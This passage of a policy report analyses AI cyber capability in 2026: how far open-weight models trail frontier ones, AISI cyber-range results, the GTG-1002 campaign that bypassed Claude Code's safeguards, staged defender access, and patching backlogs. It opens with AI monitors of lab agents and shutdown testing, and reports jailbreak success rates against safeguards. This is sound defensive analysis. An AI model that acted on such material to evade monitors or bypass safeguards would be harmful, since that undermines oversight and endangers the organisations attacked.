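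A laboratory can reduce the risk that AI reviewers share the agents' blind spots by using reviewers from a different developer, or its own older models, trained before a suspected flaw appeared. Older models may not understand newer ones' work, though, and sending transcripts to another company exposes trade secrets. The laboratory can also measure the problem by planting harmful actions among the agents' work and counting how many the AI reviewers miss. People could then spend their limited hours on those tests and on a random sample of unflagged work, where a shared blind spot would otherwise stay hidden.

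It is safer to let AI reviewers stop experiments than to give them final approval over anything that goes into a successor model. If a reviewer wrongly stops an experiment, the laboratory loses some time and computing, but if it wrongly approves a change to training data, the next model may inherit the mistake and later help to review similar changes. OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, but the failure on 20 September shows that a laboratory has to test its shutdown mechanism as regularly as its monitor.

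## How soon attackers obtain frontier capabilities

Closer oversight inside a laboratory does little to stop outsiders. They can obtain a frontier capability by misusing a service that a developer sells, stealing a model's weights, downloading an open-weight model that is about as good, or using a model from another developer that has independently reached the same capability. The delay before they obtain it ranges from almost nothing to most of a year.

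### Misuse, theft and rediscovery

Someone who wants to misuse a public AI service has to wait only until it is released and there is a way past its safeguards. Some safeguards are much easier to bypass than others. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple bypass techniques worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they were comparing their employer's product with a competitor's. A determined attacker might also use better techniques than the ones they tested.

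Theft could give attackers a model even sooner, because a thief doesn't have to wait for a release. Anthropic finished training one of the models in METR's study in July 2026 and still hadn't released it in late October. Anyone who stole it that summer could have used it for months before any customer could. Thieves have good reason to keep quiet, though, so the usual delay can only be guessed. A laboratory's security level affects how likely a theft is, but not how soon the thief can run the model afterwards.

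A second company can independently develop a frontier capability within weeks of the first. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Epoch AI dates OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in cyber capability, to 23 April. OpenAI can't have copied Mythos in 16 days, so it must already have been close. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so its release didn't give attackers free use of the capability. But a company can't keep a capability scarce by withholding its own model if a competitor is only weeks behind.

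### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

That index covers many abilities. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a separate measurement of the delay for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model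 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these figures. The delay does vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. AISI also says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

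In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a benchmark that gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. Kimi K3 outperformed earlier open-weight models but remained far behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By late September, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, by their estimate about five months after Mythos Preview first did so. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a slightly longer delay for the same model. The tests differ too much to show whether the delay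 is shrinking or growing, but five months is a reasonable planning assumption.

Open-weight models also cost less to run. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28. At those prices, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5.

### How fast offensive ability grows

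AISI measures progress with a time horizon for cyber tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

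The 4.7-month figure is fairly stable for the period it covers, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. But the tests are now too easy to measure progress since then. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

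AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had improved the model since AISI's first test without renaming it, so defenders who watch only for new releases could miss such a change.

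Those ranges contain weaknesses that AISI put there deliberately. AISI has since built a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger protections and no planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and expected no public model to solve it in 2026. The model starts without a password and has to recover the scrambled password of an administrator who controls the research part of the network. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both of the models named in the title succeeded:

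| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI's models went from never solving the range to always solving it in about four months, between GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

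### What the simulation leaves out

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an attack. This is probably the most important omission, because a security team would have had 15 hours to notice and interrupt the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several other ways AISI's test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the network's outward-facing machines. AISI described this as starting from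 "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The result is therefore much better evidence about what a model can do inside a network than about whether it can get in.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI calls its findings a floor because larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

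Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If they lag by AISI's four to seven months, counted from the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, they would reach it between mid-March and mid-June. They could reach it sooner, because the older GPT-6 Astra also solved the range.

### Real attacks

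The best-documented case is a spying campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese attackers had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it against about 30 companies and government agencies. The attackers connected Claude Code to freely available hacking tools and let it run them. It explored networks, exploited flaws, moved between machines and selected data to collect. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

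The campaign still needed people. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, which appears to describe the same operation, says the attackers lost time verifying the agent's work. More reliable models would reduce that delay, even without new hacking techniques.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks, and 69 per cent used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 6.5 per cent used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The group GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its agent could carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for instructions.

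The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. These figures may overstate the change, because Anthropic got better at detecting misuse during the year. The sample also leaves out attackers Anthropic didn't catch, those it knew too little about and those who used other companies' models.

By late 2026, attacks had disrupted public services. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Labels such as "AI-assisted" don't show how much the AI contributed, and the attackers might have succeeded without it.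 CSIS argues that the urgent problem is AI speeding up existing methods of attack, which fits most of the accounts Anthropic banned. GTG-1002 is an exception, and the Zero Energy result suggests that agents with similar abilities will become easier to obtain.

### Laboratory work in biology

The evidence on biological misuse is more mixed. A randomised trial with 153 novices found that AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to their performance in laboratory work. However, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in AISI's research, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

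Writing a good procedure is easier than carrying it out, which may explain part of the difference. A cyberattack takes place on computers, where an agent can try a step, see whether it worked and try again within seconds. In a laboratory, a novice needs materials and practical skill, and may wait days to learn that something failed. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the models it tested are now more than a year old, so it can't rule out a larger effect from current models. But it is a good reason not to assume that biological misuse will follow the same timetable as hacking.

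### What a five-month lead is worth

The delay and the doubling time together determine how far attackers are behind. If attackers trail by $d$ months and the length of task that models can complete doubles every $T$ months, the best models can complete tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{d/T}$$

With a delay of 5 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the factor is 2.1. If the doubling time halves, the same delay gives a factor of 4.4.

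| Doubling time | 4-month delay | 5-month delay | 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.35 months | 3.3 | 4.4 | 7.9 |

A larger gap helps defenders who can use the best models themselves, but for everyone else it mostly means that attackers will improve more in the next five months. If an organisation builds defences that can withstand attackers twice as capable as today's, that margin lasts 4.7 months at the slower of the last two rates and about ten weeks at the faster.

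If attackers' ability doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold over an 18-month project, and if the doubling time were half that, it would grow about 200-fold. AISI has no tasks nearly long enough to test the 200-fold figure, so it isn't a usable forecast, but it does show why a plan based on today's attackers could be badly out of date by the time the project ends.

The calculation also assumes that the delay stays at five months when progress speeds up. If only the leading closed laboratories benefit from self-improvement, open-weight developers will fall further behind. For example, if the leaders' doubling time falls to 2.35 months while that of open-weight developers stays at 4.7, open-weight developers would need another 11 months to match an ability that the leaders reach six months after the change. If both groups' doubling times halve, the delay shrinks to about two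 and a half months. Self-improvement could therefore lengthen or shorten defenders' lead time, depending on how quickly its benefits spread to other developers. Delays of four to seven months during 2026 don't yet show which is happening.

### Repairs that take longer

Finding a flaw early helps only if most systems receive the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. Selected defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, but each flaw still needs a fix, and each affected organisation has to install it.

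Defenders who install fixes slowly can use up a lead that would otherwise have been long enough. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100,000 machines have the same flaw and attackers will be able to exploit it in five months. If defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, about 3,100 will still be vulnerable when the attackers are ready. If fixing half takes six months instead, about 56,000 will be.

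A published fix can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Firefox's security fixes appear in its public code before users receive them in an update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3, which is not a frontier model, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Users had no lead time on these flaws, because an exploit could exist before they had an update to install.

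The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in internet-connected systems "within hours, not days". Few hospitals could work that fast. Papadatos, director of SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If defenders learn of a capability five months before attackers obtain it, and begin an 18-month software replacement that day, they will still be exposed for 13 months.

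### Attacks that nobody traces to AI

All these estimates depend on being able to observe what models can do and how attackers use them. Wehner (2026), in *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, argues that defenders could lose much of this information in the next few years. He goes through six sources:

| Source | What defenders learn | Why it may weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | How well models attack under controlled conditions | Models soon solve even the hardest tests |
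| Defenders' own use of AI | What attackers could do with the same models | Companies publish selectively |
| Open-source attack tools | The least that attackers have available | Developers may stop publishing them |
| Criminal forums | Which AI tools criminals want and buy | Users may move to private channels |
| Investigations after attacks | How AI contributed to a particular attack | Models may get better at hiding their traces |
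| AI companies' usage records | What attackers asked a model to do | Attackers may run open-weight models instead |

Usage records are the clearest of these sources and probably the easiest to lose. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) notes that Anthropic caught GTG-1002 only because the attackers used its platform. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had the records. Wehner expects attackers to stop using AI companies' platforms if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards get too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. AISI's prices suggest that open-weight models are already about as cost-effective for some tasks.

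Wehner bases his prediction on his own judgement of each source, and he is more optimistic about tracking what models can do than how attackers use them. Victims will still notice many attacks. Haigh thinks that break-ins by the newest models would be detectable, though detection helps only if someone responds in time. Evidence of AI's part in an attack may disappear first, especially as victims report only about 15 per cent of cybercrime to the police, according to a US Justice Department figure that Wehner cites.

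Defenders would find it harder to prepare if they lost evidence from real attacks. The four-to-seven-month delay is only the time until a comparable open-weight model becomes available. Attackers may take longer to adopt it, and only that evidence can show how much longer. If the number of known AI-enabled attacks fell, defenders would also struggle to tell whether attacks had become rarer or attackers had switched to models nobody monitors.

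## Defences that can be built before attackers catch up

Defenders can repair software without knowing exactly how attackers use AI, and for a few months after a new capability appears, they may have better tools than most attackers. AI developers try to use those months through staged access, which gives vetted defenders a capability before its wider release. A developer first decides that a model is too dangerous to sell to everyone, then chooses defenders and checks their security. The defenders then have to find and fix flaws before attackers obtain a similar model.

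### A head start for vetted defenders

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. Both companies widened access in stages:

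| Date in 2026 | Programme | Who could get access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Glasswing | 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software |
| May | Daybreak | Vetted defenders, with the most capable model in a limited preview |
| 2 June | Glasswing | About 150 more organisations, in fields such as power, water and healthcare |
| 10 August | Daybreak | Approved individuals and organisations, in two tiers |
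| 21 August | Claude Security | Anthropic's enterprise customers, through a tool that scans their code with Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Glasswing, merged into a wider programme | Applicants in three tiers |

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Of the combined total, more than 33,000 have been rated critical or high severity so far. Anthropic surveyed a limited number of partners to get their figures, and it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. There is no matching total for repairs, but Mozilla, which tested Mythos Preview, reported fixing 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

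Daybreak's lower tier, Blue, offers OpenAI's general models with fewer safeguards, and the upper tier, Red, adds models trained for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the Red model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2 per cent. OpenAI's staff used the Red model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Google repaired the one that OpenAI describes in detail. They also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, and in August OpenAI was still working with others to fix them.

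### Who is left out, and who gets in anyway

Vetted groups leave out most of the organisations that need defending. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members after the expansion, at most 0.1 per cent of those who would need the tools. OpenAI had already said, as quoted by CyberScoop, that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

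The effect on small organisations is less severe than it looks from these numbers. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a hospital benefits as soon as it installs the update, even if it has never heard of Glasswing. But the hospital gets no such help with software that only it uses, or with mistakes in its network setup. Tech Brew reports that since May, Glasswing's partners have also been free to share what they learn with other companies' security teams.

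Anthropic and OpenAI now both try to reach small organisations through security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run the model in the background and return only a patch or an alert, so the user can't ask for an attack. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI made a similar arrangement with 16 security providers. This seems the most promising way to reach an organisation with no security researchers, though someone there still has to act on the alert.

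Since October, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers can also apply to Anthropic for its lowest tier, Defense Access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) says the company aims to answer within days, but that reviews for the next tier, Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals, may take weeks. In a test of 50 attempts at simulated attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded four times under Defense Access and 34 times under Red Team Access. A researcher working alone can therefore examine a flaw with Claude's help but can't easily rehearse a whole attack.

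Access can also leak. In April an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at its data-labelling companies had obtained a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took the model's weights. Glasswing's vetting couldn't have prevented this, because the contractors weren't members.

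Admitting more members makes leaks more likely. If each member had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 22 per cent for a group of 50 and 63 per cent for a group of 200. This is a drawback of answering the complaint about small organisations by admitting more of them, and another reason to prefer tools that return only a patch.

### From a discovered flaw to a repaired machine

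AI helps with most of the steps from discovering a flaw to installing a repair, but each one still needs people:

| Step | What AI speeds up | What waits on people |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Reading code and building a trial attack | Deciding what to scan |
| Verification | Reproducing the flaw and estimating its severity | Confirming that it is real and serious |
| Disclosure | Drafting the report | Reading it and agreeing on a manageable pace |
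| Repair | Writing a patch | Reviewing and approving the patch |
| Installation | Finding machines that lack the update | Testing the update and scheduling downtime |

According to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had assessed 1,752 of these serious flaws and found that 91 per cent were real. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

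The backlog has grown since then. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 known repairs on 22 May. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws and 629 repairs. The repaired share doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of unrepaired flaws rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At the repair rate of those five months, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived. Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. It said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure probably covers only the flaws that were patched.

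In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck is much harsher. It compares 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger with 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. But maintainers can't repair flaws nobody has told them about, and most of those findings are possible flaws that no person has checked. The fairer comparison is with the roughly 5,100 flaws Anthropic had reported, which gives a repair rate of 4 per cent by the ledger's count and 12 per cent by Anthropic's. It isn't clear why the counts differ, but both rates are low. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also objected that Anthropic had withheld details that outsiders need to check its claims, and disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

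VulnCheck also says attackers have exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That is about 0.5 per cent, close to the usual rate for published flaws, so it doesn't show that the flaws Anthropic finds are less dangerous than others.

Verification remains slow because people do it. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It then introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck by moving the review work to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. That error rate comes from only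 one project, but it is far above the 9 per cent that reviewers found in May.

People who receive a report of a flaw repair it faster when they own the code and have paid staff. In Claude Security's first three weeks, companies using it repaired more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had repaired by then from Anthropic's reports.

### A shorter deadline for repairs

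People who discover a flaw usually tell the maintainer privately and set a date for publishing it, which puts pressure on the maintainer and lets users protect themselves if no fix arrives. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and the deadline doesn't apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

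Anthropic's reason is that other AI models increasingly find the same flaws, which makes it riskier to keep one secret for 90 days. Suppose attackers have a 0.1 per cent chance each day of finding a particular flaw. Their chance of finding it within 90 days is about 9 per cent. If better models raise the daily chance to 1 per cent, the 90-day chance rises to about 60 per cent. Repairing the flaw within 30 days would cut the chance that attackers find it before it is fixed to 26 per cent. Anthropic's ledger gives this argument some support, as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding the same flaws first.

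Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, is shortening its disclosure deadline more gradually, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. It will apply the same deadline to every flaw because it thinks severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

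Marcus Hutchins, a researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warns that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". This objection is serious because a deadline protects users only if the repair arrives in time. Otherwise, publication gives attackers a flaw they might not have found. Anthropic already holds reports, more than 90 days old, of serious flaws that remain unrepaired. A well-staffed vendor can probably meet a 30-day deadline, but volunteers will need help writing and reviewing patches.

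### When discovery outruns repair

A growing backlog doesn't harm every organisation equally, since attackers never use most flaws. *Cyber Superstorms* therefore counts only the flaws that force organisations across whole industries into weeks of emergency work, which it calls cyber superstorms. The article, by Jam Kraprayoon and a co-author, was published in May in The Attack Surface (2026), a newsletter from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It identifies 15 superstorms between 2014 and 2025, three in the first six years and 12 in the last six.

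The best-documented example is Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a logging tool that programmers had built into a huge range of products. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding to it. In a survey, 27 per cent of organisations said they had become less secure in other areas because the emergency took staff away from that work. Four years later, 13 per cent of the tool's downloads were still of vulnerable versions.

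Kraprayoon and his co-author put the direct cost of a superstorm at between $1 billion and $10 billion and consider three scenarios for AI's effect:

| Scenario | Superstorms a year | Direct cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2–3 | $2–30 billion |
| Moderate | 4–6 | $4–60 billion |
| Severe | 8–12 | $8–120 billion |

These numbers are rough. The cost estimates are based mainly on Log4Shell, which may have been unusually expensive, and the frequencies are assumptions not derived from evidence. The conservative scenario is also barely an increase on the rate since 2020, which has already been two a year.

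A stronger part of their argument is that crises do more harm when they overlap. If crises arrive at random and each takes six weeks to resolve, then at two a year there is a 21 per cent chance that another will begin before a team has finished with the last. The chance rises to 44 per cent at five a year and 68 per cent at ten. More reserve staff would help with this problem in a way that finding more flaws would not.

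The essay also criticises AI companies for paying mostly for discovery, where AI already helps most. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits, partly for patching open-source software. That is an improvement, although credits don't pay maintainers' salaries.

### Protection against attacks nobody has foreseen

Some defences work without anyone finding the particular flaw an attacker will use. The quickest is to remove code that outsiders don't need to reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, people who hadn't logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code, even though the feature was off by default. The maintainers changed this, and about a fifth of the code is now out of reach until a user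 logs in. Attackers who can't log in therefore can't exploit undiscovered flaws in those parts.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust normally prevent a whole class of flaws. In older languages such as C, a faulty program can read or overwrite memory that belongs to something else, and attackers often use this to take control. A company can start by writing new code in a memory-safe language, without rewriting everything first. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that the share of Android's flaws due to memory errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent over about six years, mainly because programmers wrote new code this way. Rewriting old code takes longer, though Anthropic suggests that models like Mythos could help. The protection also depends on the software that runs the code. JavaScript is memory-safe, but the V8 flaw that Google repaired made the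 browser leave out the check that keeps a program within its own memory.

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) verified the core of a small operating system. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, and the work took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. AI could reduce this work considerably, because a computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it. People would still have to write the specification, and a proof can't protect against dangers that the specification leaves out. For now, verification makes most sense for small components that everything else depends on.

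Network separation limits what an attacker can reach after breaking in. For example, a hospital might put its scanners on a network that office computers can't contact. Its engineers first have to list every connection the scanners need, but this often stalls because nobody fully understands an old system and staff can't switch it off to find out. Separation matters more now that AI agents can move through a simulated company network in hours. However, agents also got through AISI's hardest test network, which had internal barriers.

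Backups help after every other defence has failed, although they can't undo the theft of data. An attacker who controls the network will try to delete them, so at least one copy has to be out of the network's reach. Organisations also need to practise restoring their systems. If a hospital has 200 terabytes of data and can restore a gigabyte per second, copying alone takes more than two days. A rehearsal would reveal that delay, along with any missing passwords or corrupted files, before patients depended on the restored systems.

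In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. This stops some attacks whatever AI model the customer used, because a digital design is harmless until someone makes it. But screening depends partly on predicting the threat. In *Science* in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. Updated software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Screening also fails if a customer can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, so it needs laws or agreements that cover nearly all suppliers.

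### Why more investment can help attackers first

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in some conflicts, when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. For example, if a few soldiers guard a long border, an invader can look for a gap, and enlarging both armies makes it easier to get through one. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, no gaps remain.

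Software can work the same way. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share $p$ of them. If defenders repair a share $f$ of the flaws they find, the expected number that attackers can use is

$$100\,p\,(1 - fp)$$

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair 80% | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|---|
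| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 50 |

When defenders repair everything they find, the second column follows Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. Better search helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that it helps defenders. If defenders repair only some of what they find, they gain much less from the later stage, and if they repair half or less, they never reach it. The formula treats repair as a single share, whereas real repairs continue for months. Even so, open-source maintainers' 12 per cent is far below half.

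Attackers and defenders who use similar models will often find the same flaws, so the results are better for defenders than the table shows. The growing number of duplicates suggests that this overlap is already substantial. The overlap helps defenders only if they search first and finish the repair, so the value of staged access depends on maintainers as well as the model.

The model's other assumption, that the number of flaws is fixed, is doubtful. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which suggests that old code contains more flaws than people thought. A better model can also find flaws that its predecessor missed. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Each new model may therefore restart the race between attackers and defenders, even on code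 that defenders thought they had fixed.

Programmers also keep adding flaws. If new code adds ten a month and defenders take three months on average to find and repair each one, there will be about 30 at any time, however long the defenders keep working. If AI helps programmers write eight times as much code at the same error rate, the number rises to 240. Defenders would have to cut the average time to about 11 days to get back to 30.

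Defenders could instead catch flaws before release, when attackers can't yet see the code. If a scan caught 90 per cent of the 80 new flaws each month, only about 24 would exist at any time, even if repairs still took three months. Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026) describes a service that scans changes repeatedly and reopens a report if an old flaw returns. Garfinkel and Dafoe's later, defensive stage is therefore still possible for software that keeps changing, but defenders have to keep paying for the scans.

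### Using the delay to adapt

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that trying to keep a capability scarce indefinitely will probably fail, because the cost of matching it keeps falling as methods and chips improve. Preventing its spread would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and research. She argues that society should instead use the buffer to prepare for wide availability. Her argument doesn't depend on predicting when a capability will first appear, because the buffer begins only when it does.

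Glasswing, an early test of this approach, has had mixed results. Open-weight models began building complete exploits about five months after Mythos Preview did. In that time, large companies repaired many flaws in their own products, but open-source maintainers fell further behind. The delay was long enough for organisations that already had security staff and a fast way to send out updates, but others had to build those first.

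Self-improvement could halve this delay if open-weight developers share in the faster progress, which would leave many defenders too little time. Toner's argument still partly holds, because faster AI also helps defenders, but it doesn't speed up all their work equally. Suppose a repair takes ten days to write and another 20 to review, test and install. If AI writes it ten times faster, the total falls from 30 days to 21, a 30 per cent reduction, while the time available falls by half.

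Before any new capability appears, defenders can shorten those remaining 20 days by rehearsing emergency updates and deciding who may approve them. They can also start slow projects, such as separating networks, without waiting for a particular threat.

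## Choosing preparations when the speed of progress is unknown

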